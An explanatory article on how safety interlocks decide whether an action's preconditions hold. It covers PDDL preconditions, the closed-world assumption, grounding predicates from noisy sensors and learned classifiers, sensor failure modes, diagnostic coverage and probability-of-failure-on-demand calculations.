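# How safety interlocks judge action preconditions from noisy sensors

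## What does a safety interlock check before a machine acts?

A safety interlock prevents a machine from taking a hazardous action unless required conditions hold. A stamping press with an interlocked guard will not close its dies while the guard is open. A car with an ignition interlock will not start until the driver gives a breath sample below the alcohol limit. Interlocks can be mechanical, electrical or software-based, and many combine the three.

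For industrial machinery, the reference definition of an interlock comes from *Safety of machinery* (2024), an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard that covers interlocks on guards (the doors, covers and fences around dangerous moving parts). It defines an interlock as a device that prevents hazardous machine functions from operating under specified conditions, "generally as long as a guard is not closed". A typical device has a magnet on the door and a switch on the frame. Closing the door brings the magnet close enough to change the switch's state, which sends the signal "guard closed" to the control system. If someone opens the guard while the machine is running, the machine receives a stop command. Some guards also lock, and stay locked until the hazard has ceased. Closing and locking these guards does not by itself start the machine, because an interlock only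 permits an action that an operator or a program still has to request.

The switch is one part of the safety function, which also includes the logic that evaluates the signal and an actuator that acts on the result, such as a relay that cuts power to the motors.

A robot arm in a factory cell, for example, might carry parts from a home position to a workbench, sweeping over a floor area that people sometimes walk through. The arm may move only if that area is clear. The ISO (2025) standard for robot cells covers such installations, including safeguarded spaces, monitoring of speed and separation distance, and interlocks on starting and restarting.

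"The zone is clear" is a predicate, a statement about the world that is either true or false. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a doctoral dissertation on robot planning, defines a predicate as a Boolean function of the physical state, which returns 1 or 0 for any arrangement of the robot and its surroundings. Someone has to specify that function in advance by deciding where the zone ends and whether a forklift or a dropped glove counts as an obstruction. Because the predicate must be true before the arm may start, it is also a precondition of the movement.

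The gate is the logic inside the interlock that permits or blocks a proposed action. The arm's gate has one rule, which permits the movement if "zone clear" is true and blocks it otherwise. The rule takes a truth value as input, but a laser scanner produces distances and a camera produces pixels. Grounding is the procedure that turns such readings into "true" or "false", and it can be as simple as a switch contact or as complex as a trained neural network.

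### Writing an action as preconditions and effects

The standard notation for preconditions comes from early AI research on robots. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a planning program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The program holds a "world model", a set of logical statements about where things are, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present model to one in which the goal is true. Each action has a name, preconditions and effects. The effects are an add list of statements that become true and a delete list of statements the planner can no longer rely on. For example, the precondition for pushing an object from one place to another is that the robot and the object are both at the starting place.

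Later planners needed a common format. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, supplied one for a planning competition, the Planning Domain Definition Language. In PDDL the arm's movement looks like this:

```
(:action reach-bench
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (arm-at home) (zone-clear))
  :effect (and (arm-at bench) (not (arm-at home))))
```

The arm must be at its home position and the zone must be clear. Afterwards the arm is at the bench and no longer at home. PDDL has no separate delete list, so the `not` in the last line marks the fact to delete.

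To write the same thing in set notation, let the current state *s* be the set of all predicates that are true at a given moment, and let Pre(A), Add(A) and Del(A) be the preconditions, add list and delete list of an action A. In the basic STRIPS case, as Quartey describes it, A is applicable when *s* contains every precondition, Pre(A) ⊆ *s*. The predicted next state is (*s* \ Del(A)) ∪ Add(A), which removes the deleted statements and then adds the new ones. The action changes {arm-at home, zone-clear} to {arm-at bench, zone-clear}.

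The predicate "zone clear" is still true in the model after the robot moves, although nobody has checked the floor again. In both STRIPS and PDDL, a predicate keeps its truth value unless an action's effects change it. This convention means the planner doesn't have to prove after every step that the walls are still in place. It also means that the model doesn't change when a person walks into the cell, because walking in is not one of the robot's actions.

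Nilsson and Fikes drew a related distinction between operators, which change the model during planning, and their associated routines, which move the robot. A planner can therefore check "zone clear" long before the arm moves, so a safety interlock has to check it again when the movement starts and keep checking until it ends. The stop command in ISO's definition of an interlocking guard serves this purpose. PDDL can similarly require a condition to hold throughout an action. Despite the name, its optional "safety constraints" are weaker, because a plan may violate one along the way as long as it is true again by the end.

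A list of preconditions covers only what its writer thought of. Even when the zone is clear, the gripper may be holding a part too loosely, or a hydraulic hose may be about to burst. AI researchers call this the qualification problem. In John McCarthy's example, crossing a river by rowing boat requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and matched to each other, and whoever writes down these requirements can always think of more. In PDDL, an action with no stated preconditions is always executable, so a condition left off the list cannot block the action.

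### Deterministic gates and wrong inputs

A gate is deterministic when the same inputs always give the same verdict. The arm's gate is deterministic, as are most gates built from relays or simple program logic. Deterministic gates are easy to test because an engineer can try every combination of inputs and compare each verdict with the intended one.

Determinism has no bearing on whether the inputs are true. If grounding marks "zone clear" as true while a technician is kneeling behind a pallet, the gate permits the movement, and it will do so every time the same input recurs. Quartey makes the point for whole plans: a plan that is correct by construction is correct relative to its specification, its grounding and its action model. In practice the planner, like the gate, works with an estimate of the state. Write *ŝ* for the set of predicates that grounding has marked as true, as opposed to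 *s*, the set that really is true. The gate tests Pre(A) ⊆ *ŝ*, while safety depends on Pre(A) ⊆ *s*. The two tests can disagree in two ways:

- In a false permit, the gate allows an action although its precondition does not hold (Pre(A) ⊆ *ŝ* but Pre(A) ⊈ *s*). The arm moves with a person in the zone.
- In a false block, the gate stops an action although its precondition holds (Pre(A) ⊆ *s* but Pre(A) ⊈ *ŝ*). The arm stands still in front of an empty floor.

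Under NASA's software safety requirements, safety-critical software must perform prerequisite checks before it executes safety-critical commands, and must separately check the integrity of its inputs and outputs. An integrity check can catch an impossible reading, such as a distance of minus four metres, but is much less likely to catch a plausible reading that is wrong.

Making one kind of error rarer usually makes the other commoner. Imagine a camera system that gives each image a score from 0 to 100 for how strongly it resembles a scene with a person in it. The gate blocks the arm when the score reaches a threshold. Engineers try the system on 1,000 images with a person and 1,000 without, and obtain the following (invented) results:

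| Gate blocks at a score of | False permits (of 1,000 images with a person) | False blocks (of 1,000 empty images) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 90 | 5 |
| 50 or more | 20 | 30 |
| 20 or more | 4 | 180 |

Some people in dark clothing score lower than some empty floors with a coat on a hook, so moving the threshold to reduce false permits increases false blocks, and vice versa. A gate could eliminate false permits by always blocking, or false blocks by always permitting, but it would then be useless. Reducing both errors requires better information, for example from a sensor that distinguishes people from coats more reliably.

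Setting the threshold as low as possible is often right for a robot arm, since a stopped arm loses production time and a moving one can kill. However, a lower threshold causes more false blocks, which can make the arm less safe by giving operators a reason to disable the interlock. ISO calls this "defeat" and defines it as a reasonably foreseeable action that makes an interlock inoperative or bypasses it. Its list of readily available means includes screws, coins, adhesive tape and string, and the standard devotes a chapter to designs that reduce the motivation to defeat interlocks. A gate that stops the arm in one empty scene out of five gives workers a strong reason to do so. Once a worker has taped over the sensor, the interlock can no longer prevent the false permits that the cautious threshold was meant to avoid.

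### The closed-world assumption

A list of true facts needs a convention for what to conclude about statements that are not on it. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) named the two possible conventions. Under the open-world assumption, a statement that the database neither proves nor refutes is unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, any statement that the database does not prove counts as false.

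Reiter's example is an airline database. If it has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, a user concludes that the flight does not connect them. The convention is practical because false statements usually far outnumber true ones, and storing every route that an airline does not fly would be impractical. But Reiter stressed that it presumes total knowledge of the domain, with "no gaps in our knowledge". An airline can meet this condition for its own flights because it sets the timetable, and a flight missing from the timetable does not depart. A factory has no equivalent schedule of where people will be on its floor, so it cannot meet the condition for them.

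PDDL adopts the closed-world assumption by default. It treats every predicate that the initial conditions do not state to be true as false, unless the planning domain declares an "open-world" requirement. Similarly, "not P" succeeds whenever the attempt to establish P fails. The manual by Ghallab and colleagues gives the example of a plan to evacuate friendly forces from an area and then shell it, with the precondition that no friendly unit is in the area. Under the default assumption, this precondition is satisfied even if a friendly unit is still there, as long as nobody has reported it.

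The robot cell has the same difficulty, and the wording of the precondition determines whether a missing fact blocks the arm or lets it move. If the precondition is `(zone-clear)`, the arm is blocked unless something has established that the zone is clear, because the predicate is otherwise false. If it is `(not (person-in-zone))`, the arm can move whenever no person has been detected. The two versions mean nearly the same thing to a human reader, but they have opposite effects when the camera has a dirty lens, a person is standing behind a pillar, or the detection program has crashed and returns an empty list.

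A positively worded precondition such as "zone clear" is not enough if the perception software sets it to true whenever the person detector finds nobody. The software is then treating "no person detected" as "no person present", which moves the closed-world assumption from the planner into the perception code, where a reviewer of the gate's logic will not see it. Quartey warns against this with a household example in which failure to detect a book is not evidence that no book exists. That is somewhat too strong as a general claim. If a detector seldom misses people and has an unobstructed view of the whole floor, finding no one is evidence of absence, with a strength that can be expressed as a probability. If the detector cannot see half the floor, its result provides no evidence about that half.

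Under an open-world reading, the predicate can be "unknown" as well as true or false, and designers have to decide how the gate handles "unknown". For the robot arm, the cautious rule is to treat it as "false" and block the action.

### Fail-safe design and its limits

That rule is an example of fail-safe design, in which a failure leaves the system at least as safe as before. The idea is much older than software. On a railway semaphore, a horizontal arm means "stop", and a cable holds the arm up to show "clear". If the cable breaks, gravity returns the arm to "stop". Truck air brakes work similarly. Air pressure holds the brakes off, and springs apply them when a leak lets the pressure drop.

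In the robot cell, a light beam across the entrance can do the same job. The receiver sends a signal as long as light reaches it, and the gate permits movement only while it gets that signal. A person who breaks the beam stops the arm, and so does a dead lamp, a cut wire or a loss of power. A software gate can work the same way by permitting an action only on a valid and recent "true", and by blocking it when the value is missing, outdated or contradictory. Under the NASA requirements, the software must also respond to abnormal conditions quickly enough to prevent the hazardous event.

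This kind of fail-safe design protects against failures that interrupt a signal, but it does little against a false signal that arrives on time and appears normal. Stray light from another lamp can make the receiver register an unbroken beam while a person stands in it, and a camera system that is working perfectly can still misclassify a crouching technician as a crate.

The approach also assumes that a safe state exists, and which state is safe depends on the hazard. A door that locks when the power fails keeps intruders out, but in a fire it traps the people inside. Stopping is normally safe for a robot arm, but not if the arm has pinned someone against the bench. ISO therefore includes requirements for escape and emergency releases on guards that lock.

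Blocking some functions is dangerous. Safety analysts at NASA begin by sorting functions into those that must work and those that must not work. Deploying a solar array is a must-work function, because a spacecraft that depends on the array will run out of power without it. NASA's example still keeps the deployment mechanism powered off when the software starts, and the software removes the inhibit only after receiving commands in the correct order. A false permit could open the array at the wrong time, and a persistent false block could end the mission.

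An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for a technician, as the arm can. An interlock that blocked action after every doubtful reading would disable functions that keep the aircraft in the air, so designers rely on redundancy instead. In one common arrangement, three identical units perform the same task and a circuit compares their outputs. If one unit fails, the other two continue. If those two then disagree, the system disconnects and leaves the task to the pilots.

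## How does a sensor reading become a statement such as "the cup is in the gripper"?

A robot that carries cups to a sink should not set off until the cup is in its gripper. Its sensors measure pixel values from the camera, the angles of the finger joints and the current in the finger motor. Grounding has to turn these numbers into "true" or "false" for the statement "the cup is in the gripper".

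### The symbol grounding problem

The general difficulty takes its name from a cognitive science paper, *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, in which Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a computer could have a meaning of their own, rather than one that exists only in the heads of the people who read them. He compared a purely symbolic program to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains unfamiliar characters with more unfamiliar characters, so the learner never reaches a meaning. A planner that manipulates `in(cup, gripper)` is in a similar position, because it would run exactly the same if the programmer had called the predicate `P17`.

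Defenders of symbolic AI replied that the symbols only need connecting to the world "in the right way". Harnad objected that this skipped the hard part, picking out the objects and events that a symbol refers to. He argued that a raw copy of the sensory input is enough to compare two horses but not to identify one as a horse, because the images of horses, mules and donkeys blend into each other. Identification requires a feature detector, usually learned, that keeps only the features that reliably separate members of a category from the things people might confuse with them. The most basic symbols are then names for the categories that these detectors pick out. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad aimed his criticism only at symbolic AI and was hopeful that combining symbols with neural networks could solve the problem.

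An interlock needs much less than Harnad wanted, because it doesn't have to understand what a cup is. Engineers supply the meaning, and they need the symbol to be true exactly when the condition holds. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) gives a definition that suits this purpose. A symbol names both a test that the robot can run on its current state, called the grounding classifier, and the set of all states that pass the test, called the grounding set.

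Let *Z* be the set of states that pass the test for "cup in gripper", and *C* the set of states in which the cup really is in the gripper. States in *Z* but not in *C* lead to false permits, and states in *C* but not in *Z* lead to false blocks. Because of sensor noise, the same arrangement of cup and fingers can pass the test at one moment and fail it the next, so *Z* has no sharp boundary.

### Anchoring a symbol to one object

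"The cup" must also refer to one particular cup, and keep referring to it while the robot moves. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000), in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, called this problem anchoring. The system has to link each symbol to the sensor data from the object it stands for, and maintain that link over time. Every robot with a symbolic component has to do this, but they found no earlier systematic study of it. Coradeschi and Loutfi, in *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, treat anchoring as a part of symbol grounding limited to physical objects, so it covers "cup-22" but not the general property "blue".

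In one framework, an anchor is a record with three parts: a symbol, a percept (measurements assumed to come from one object) and a signature (the best current estimates of the object's properties). One function creates an anchor when a percept matches no existing anchor, another finds an anchor that fits a description, and a third tracks the object by linking its anchor to newer percepts.

In one example, a robot with a camera and an electronic nose patrols a corridor and inspects garbage cans. The anchor for the first can persists while the percepts linked to it change, and it keeps the recorded smell until the next inspection replaces it. When someone takes a can away, its anchor loses some of its "life" value each time the robot expects to detect the can and doesn't. The system deletes the anchor when this value reaches zero.

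A gripper needs this kind of memory because the arm often hides the cup from the camera. But if someone removes an object, the robot's model still contains it for a while, and a precondition that depends on the object still passes. The designer has to decide how long an unconfirmed value may count as true.

### One signal and a threshold

The simplest grounding procedure compares one number with a limit. Harnad mentions a thermostat that turns the furnace on below 70 degrees and off above 70, although nothing inside the device represents that rule. Similarly, a gripper can close its fingers until they stop, and if a gap of more than 5 mm remains, the software sets "cup in gripper" to true.

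The gap between the fingers is a proxy signal, a quantity the robot measures in place of the condition that matters. Konidaris and colleagues observe that a robot does not directly sense the truth values of its planning symbols, so it always has to infer them. The inference can fail because a sponge between the fingers or a jammed finger joint produces the same reading as the cup. A second signal narrows the possibilities. If the cup is 75 mm wide, the test can require a gap between 72 and 78 mm and a motor current high enough to show that the fingers are pressing on something, although a jam jar of the same width would still pass.

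Single-signal tests remain common in safety engineering because they are cheap and fast, and because an engineer can list most of the things that could produce a given reading, which nobody can do for a camera image. Designers can also arrange the machine so that the proxy rarely differs from the condition it stands for. On a guard door, they place the magnet and switch so that little except closing the door brings them together. Designers have less control over the surroundings of an aircraft's landing gear. Aircraft systems may use compression of the struts as the sign that the aircraft is on the ground, and accidents have followed when the compression did not match the aircraft's actual state.

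### A hand-written test on estimated positions

When perception software estimates where each object is, a predicate can be a geometric formula. The following test for `on(a, b)`, meaning that object *a* rests on object *b*, uses invented but realistic tolerances:

```
on(a, b) is true if all three hold:
  |bottom(a) - top(b)| <= 10 mm
  the centre of a lies above the footprint of b
  a has moved less than 5 mm in the last second
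```

Suppose the table top is at a height of 750 mm and the software estimates that the underside of a cup is at 754 mm. The gap is 4 mm, the cup's centre is above the table and the cup is not moving, so `on(cup, table)` is true.

The first line needs a tolerance because position estimates are noisy. If the estimated gap follows a normal distribution around the true gap, with a standard deviation of 5 mm, a test with a 10 mm tolerance wrongly returns "false" about 5% of the time for a cup standing on the table. Widening the tolerance to 15 mm reduces this to 0.3%. But if the gripper is holding the cup motionless 12 mm above the table, the test wrongly returns "true" 34% of the time with the 10 mm tolerance and 73% with the 15 mm tolerance. If "open the fingers" has the precondition `on(cup, table)`, each wrong "true" is a false permit, and the robot drops the cup.

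The formula also makes assumptions about shape. A ball lying in a bowl is well below the bowl's rim, so `on(ball, bowl)` is false. If the cup stands on a thick saucer, `on(cup, table)` is false, which may not be what the programmer intended. Many systems simplify further by treating every object as a box. *Using Domain Knowledge to Correct Anchoring Errors in a Cognitive Architecture* (Mininger and Laird, 2019) does this for a robot arm that moves foam blocks, and warns that calculations of overlap and occlusion become inaccurate when objects do not fill their boxes.

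Their robot treats a block as having moved if its estimated position changes by more than 2 cm, and as having grown if its estimated volume rises by more than 20%. They tuned these thresholds by hand. A lower threshold makes the robot spend time on noise, while a higher one makes it miss real changes. The great advantage of such tests is that people can read them, so when `on(cup, table)` comes out wrong, an engineer can find the line of code responsible.

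### A classifier trained on examples

Nobody has a good formula for deciding whether "the cup is broken" or "the cloth is folded" is true. A neural network can learn to judge such statements from labelled images, but labelling is laborious because someone may have to mark more than a hundred statements as true or false for a single image.

*Grounding Predicates through Actions* (Migimatsu and Bohg, 2021) derives training labels from the preconditions and effects of actions. If a video is labelled "picking a cup up", the cup is not in the hand in the first image and is in the hand in the last. Migimatsu and Bohg wrote PDDL definitions for 172 everyday manipulations, using 35 predicates, and used them to label 132,853 videos automatically. They roughly estimate that writing the definitions takes an expert four working days, while producing equivalent labels by hand would take 690. The labels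 are partial because an action doesn't determine every predicate. Picking up a cup doesn't show whether a door is open, for example, so the door gets no label and doesn't affect training for that video.

The trained network receives an image with boxes around the objects in question and outputs a probability for each predicate. The order of the boxes matters, since it distinguishes "the spoon is in the cup" from "the cup is in the spoon". On test videos, 93% of its answers agreed with the labels. Its accuracy varied greatly between predicates, as these results from the better of two training methods show:

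| Predicate | Precision (share of "true" answers that were correct) | Recall (share of true cases that it found) |
|---|---|---|
| `in(a, b)` | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| `touching(a, b)` | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| `closed(a)` | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| `on(a, b)` | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| `broken(a)` | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| `far(a)` | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.92 over the whole test set but 0.65 when calculated for each predicate and then averaged. The overall score is higher because common predicates count for more in it, and the network did well on most of those.

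"The cup is in the hand" is an instance of `in(a, b)`, which had one of the better results. A gate that relied on `on(a, b)` would do much worse, blocking about half of the actions it should permit, and about a fifth of its permits would be false. The second figure holds only for the mix of cases in the test videos, because the share of false permits rises when true cases become rarer. Current networks may well do better than one from 2021, but a network with a good overall score can still be weak on some predicates, and a gate depends on the particular predicates in its rule.

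These scores measure agreement with labels inferred from the actions, because the videos came with no independent record of what was true in each image. If a cup slips from someone's fingers in a video labelled "picking up", the label is wrong and a correct answer counts as an error. Migimatsu and Bohg also tested the method in a simulated grid world with keys, doors and a chest, where complete labels were available. Training on partial labels gave an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 1.00 for complete labels, and ten times as much data eliminated the difference. This supports the labelling method, though simple computer-drawn scenes are much easier to classify than real kitchens.

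They also connected the network, without retraining it, to a robot that puts fruit into containers. The system updated its predicates ten times a second, so the planner could respond when a grasp failed. The approach requires actions that change the predicate, so it would have difficulty learning their example, "the sky is blue".

### Symbols derived from the robot's own skills

In all of these methods, a person chooses the predicates. Konidaris and colleagues argue that the choice should follow from what the robot can do. They define a skill, such as picking up a key, by a control program, the set of states in which the program can start (its initiation set), and a stopping condition. A plan made of such skills is guaranteed to be executable only if every state in which one skill might end is in the initiation set of the next. The robot therefore needs symbols for these sets of states, and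 they prove that a specific collection of these symbols is necessary and sufficient for planning.

In one example, a robot has to fetch a key and open a lock. If it has skills for approaching the objects, picking up the key and turning it, four true-or-false variables are enough: whether it is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open. The same four are enough in a small grid and for a real robot with cameras and motors, because the skills handle the extra detail. In a physical experiment, a mobile robot learned its own symbols from point clouds, map locations and joint angles. One symbol corresponds to "the cupboard door is open", which the robot had to know to tell whether it could pick up a bottle inside.

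This gives the boundary between "open" and "closed" a justification that a threshold such as 40 degrees lacks, because the door counts as open when the arm can get the bottle. For a safety interlock, however, the argument is incomplete. An initiation set contains the states in which a skill works, and an arm can sweep across a factory floor whether or not someone is standing at the edge of its path. "Zone clear" becomes a symbol only if the designer counts endangering a person as a failure of the skill. A robot that learns from experience would also need examples of that failure. Symbols that are sufficient for planning may therefore leave out conditions needed for safety.

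### Predicates from pretrained models

A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, can propose predicates as well as evaluate them. *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) used a VLM for both. In its table-cleaning task, the system starts with six human demonstrations. The VLM receives the images taken before and after each step, along with the names of the actions and objects, and proposes predicates such as `NoObjectsOnTop(table)`. A program removes duplicates and proposals that mention objects not in the scene. The VLM then labels the remaining predicates in the images, and a search procedure selects a small subset that makes planning efficient, which also filters out predicates that the VLM labels unreliably. With fewer than 15 demonstrations per task, a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, learned to solve two long tasks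 in new surroundings.

While the robot is working, the system evaluates each predicate by asking the VLM a yes-no question about images, so the truth value is only as reliable as the VLM's answers. The VLM can answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and the system treats "unknown" as "false". As with the closed-world assumption, this is cautious for a positively worded precondition such as `NoObjectsOnTop(table)` but not for a negated one, which an "unknown" answer would satisfy.

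*EXOPREDICATOR* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) represents each predicate as a short Python program that queries a VLM. A language model proposes the programs, and a search keeps those that best explain the recorded events, favouring fewer predicates. The action models separate conditions that must hold at the start from those that must hold throughout, and "zone clear" requires this distinction. The system also learns from failed plans. In one simulated jug-filling task, it spills water, revises its model and then succeeds. Learning from failure is reasonable for that task, but an interlock should have its preconditions before the first accident.

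*Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the choice of rules to human experts and trains a network to judge from images how true each predicate in them is. A rule in its system, NEUPRO, might be that a scene is unsafe if the robot is holding scissors and the scissors are close to a person. A pretrained detector finds the objects in an image, and a small network gives each statement about them a soft truth value between 0 and 1. The system computes "not" by subtracting the value from 1, "and" by multiplying the values, and "or" by taking a smooth approximation of the largest value. If "holding scissors" has the value 0.9 and "scissors close to person" has 0.8, the rule has the value 0.72.

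Because these operations are differentiable, the network can learn from labels that only state whether an image satisfies a rule. Training passes the error back through the rule to adjust the predicates. NEUPRO classified 92% of test scenes correctly in a combined evaluation of all seven tasks. It also distinguished a cup held above a laptop, which is unsafe, from a towel in the same place. Ordinary image classifiers trained separately for each task reached 96% or more on four of the seven. Besides its accuracy, NEUPRO is appealing because it can show which statements led to an "unsafe" verdict.

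Robotics has used soft values since at least 1999, when Andersson, Coradeschi and Saffiotti used fuzzy sets to represent uncertainty when linking symbols to cars detected by an unmanned helicopter's vision system. A soft value of 0.72 should not be read as a 72% chance, because NEUPRO's rules both multiply values and take the largest. Multiplying probabilities is correct when the statements are independent, while taking the largest is correct when one statement includes all the others. Multiplying five conditions at 0.9 each gives 0.59, even if a single blurred patch of the image causes the doubt about all five. The gate must also either permit or block the action, so someone still has to choose a cut-off.

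### Four sources of grounding error

A predicate can be wrong even when every sensor meets its specification. One reason is that a sensor may measure only a proxy for the condition. For example, it may correctly measure a 75 mm gap between the fingers when they are holding a jar instead of the cup. Recalibrating the sensor would not fix this error. A different kind of signal might, as might a redesign in which fewer situations produce the same reading.

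Learned predicates can rely on hidden proxies. A network that learns "in the hand" from videos of people picking things up could respond to the posture of the hand rather than to the object. Training on labels for whole rules adds another risk, since a rule can give the right result even if its individual predicates do not mean what their names suggest. Ye and colleagues tested for this by reusing predicates from one task in another, and the predicates remained accurate. That is good evidence against the problem in their dataset, although they checked individual predicates on only five test images each.

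A threshold can also be arbitrary because the concept it represents is vague. Coradeschi and Loutfi give the example of "a large ball", which covers a range of sizes with no definite boundary. "Close to a person" is similar: one engineer might choose 30 cm and another a metre, and a more accurate distance sensor would not settle the disagreement. It helps to replace the vague concept with one based on the interlock's purpose, such as "closer than the distance the arm needs to stop".

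Sometimes the test is right about an object, but the symbol is attached to the wrong object. Mininger and Laird list five ways anchoring fails. A system can create an anchor for an object that does not exist, have none for an object that does, give a known object a new anchor, merge several objects into one anchor, or split one object among several anchors. They measured the consequences with six foam blocks. The robot had to find, for example, the heaviest block. It could learn a block's weight only by placing it on a scale, so each time it lost track of a block, it had to weigh that block again.

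The version that relied only on its perceptual tracker failed even on the easiest layout. The arm hid each block while moving it, and the tracker could not match the block that reappeared with the one that had vanished. The complete version, which also used knowledge about the robot's own movements, hidden objects and how the camera software merges or splits blocks, succeeded on all four layouts. Even that version cannot detect when the tracker has swapped the identities of two objects. A gate that requires `in(cup-22, gripper)` would then permit the action while the gripper held cup-23. Athalye and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that each description, such as "blue mop", identifies exactly one object, but this assumption fails if there are two blue mops.

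Finally, the vocabulary may lack a predicate that the safety check needs. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that NEUPRO can overlook a danger if the experts left out a rule or an object property, and that it has no information about objects the detector misses. Predicate invention does not reliably fill such gaps, because the selection procedure can discard useful predicates. Athalye and colleagues select predicates that make planning efficient, using demonstrations in which every action succeeded. If no demonstration included a hand on the table, a predicate such as "no hands on the table" would not improve the plans, and the search could discard it even if the VLM had proposed it. Accuracy tests will not reveal the omission, because they cover only the predicates that the system has.

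## How do sensors fail, and how much do redundancy and testing help?

Even a well-designed grounding test returns the wrong truth value if the sensor that feeds it breaks. Suppose a distance sensor in the robot cell points across the zone at a wall 4 m away. The software sets "zone clear" to true when the reading is above 3.8 m, because a person in the beam would give a shorter distance. The sensor can fail in several ways:

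| Failure | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck value | The reading stays at 4.0 m whatever happens in the zone | False permit |
| Drift | The reading creeps up by 1 cm a month, so after two years a person at 3.70 m appears at 3.94 m | False permit near the wall |
| Bias | After a calibration mistake, every reading is 30 cm too long | False permit near the wall |
| Dropout | The signal disappears | False block, if the gate treats a missing value as "false" |
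| Saturation | A faulty amplifier drives the reading to its maximum of 10 m | False permit |
| Spurious pulse | Electrical interference produces a single reading of 1 m | Brief false block |

Broken sensors often keep producing readings. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, examined about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. They counted 54 dangerous failures of tank level sensors that automatic checks had missed. The sensor gave erratic or wrong readings in 41 of these failures, and froze or stopped responding in only 7.

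Integrity checks can catch some of these faults. The wall is never more than 4 m away, so rejecting any reading above 4.1 m catches the saturated sensor at once and the biased one as soon as the zone is empty. The stuck sensor is harder to catch, because its 4.0 m reading is correct for an empty zone. But a healthy sensor's readings usually flicker by a millimetre or so, so a value that never changes is suspicious. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists monitoring for stuck and out-of-range values among its protective measures, along with comparing the safety sensor's reading with that of the ordinary control system.

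### Safe, dangerous, detected and undetected failures

The harm a fault can do depends on the direction of the error. A reading stuck at 1 m keeps the arm still, while one stuck at 4 m lets it move with someone in its path. Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with active electronic safety systems, therefore classifies failures by their effect. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* defines safe failures as those that could cause an unnecessary stop, and dangerous failures as those that may prevent the system from working when needed. In an interlock, safe failures lead to false blocks and dangerous ones to false permits.

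A failure is "detected" if automatic diagnostics reveal it. The system can respond to a detected dangerous failure by stopping the machine and calling a technician. An undetected dangerous failure can stay hidden for months, until someone tests the sensor or the arm fails to stop for a person in front of it.

Much of interlock design aims to make such failures either safe or detectable. A normally energised circuit, like that of the light beam across the cell entrance, makes broken-wire failures safe because any loss of current stops the machine. Many industrial sensors apply the same idea to measured values, which they send as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. The lowest valid reading is 4 milliamps, so a current of zero indicates a fault.

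If the signal wire in this kind of circuit touches the 24-volt supply, the gate receives "clear" permanently. Light curtains, which place a row of beams across an opening, guard against this by testing their own outputs. Two output wires carry 24 volts while the opening is clear. At regular intervals the curtain switches one of them off, too briefly for the machine to react, and checks that the voltage drops. If it doesn't, the output has failed or another source is feeding the wire, and the curtain can still stop the machine through the other output. The test pulses on the two wires come at different times, so they also reveal a short circuit between the wires.

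The relay that cuts power to the motors needs a check too, because its metal contacts can weld together. A safety relay has a feedback circuit that shows whether the contacts have opened, and it prevents a restart if they haven't.

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect. If λ_DD is the rate of dangerous detected failures and λ_DU the rate of dangerous undetected ones, coverage is λ_DD / (λ_DD + λ_DU). Coverage varies greatly between components. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop presentation from an industry group, works through a system that shuts off a pipeline when the pressure gets too high. Its failure rates give a coverage of over 99% for the processor and 62% for a pressure sensor. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) gives only 5% for shutdown valves, which can stand open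 for a year and show little sign of having seized.

### Proof tests and the probability of failure on demand

Proof tests, done at fixed intervals, are meant to find the failures that diagnostics miss. For example, a technician puts a test object in the zone and checks that the arm stops. Between tests, the probability that the sensor has failed unnoticed keeps rising.

The usual measure of this risk is the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), where a "demand" is an occasion when the interlock has to act. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) treats PFD as mean unavailability, the fraction of time when the safety function would not work if needed. The measure applies to interlocks that have to act no more than once a year.

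Suppose the robot cell has a rear entrance, and someone walks in there while the arm is moving about once in ten years. A single sensor watches the entrance. Its rate of dangerous undetected failures, λ, is one per million hours, or about one in 114 years. The time between proof tests, T, is a year, or 8,760 hours. If the failure rate is constant, the probability that the sensor has failed by *t* hours after a test is about λ*t*. This probability rises from zero to λT, or 0.0088, just before the next test. The average is half of that:

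PFD ≈ λT / 2 ≈ 0.0044

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, reach the same result by noting that a hidden failure lasts half the test interval on average. In this example, the sensor would be out of action one in every 230 times someone walks in. This would happen about once in 2,300 years in a single cell, but a company with a thousand such cells could expect it about every two years.

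IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, first published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in 1998. Its full formula also includes repair times and detected failures, which usually add little because a detected failure lasts only until someone repairs it. Repair takes eight hours for the pressure sensors in the 61508 Association's example.

More frequent testing reduces the PFD in proportion, so monthly tests lower the single sensor's PFD to 0.00037. HSE's rule of thumb is to make the test interval about ten times shorter than both the average time between failures and the average time between demands. A yearly test therefore suits the rear entrance. It would be far too infrequent at the main entrance, where people walk in several times a day, because the next person to enter after a failure would be exposed to it. For interlocks used this often,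 engineers instead calculate the rate of dangerous failures per hour and rely much more on diagnostics.

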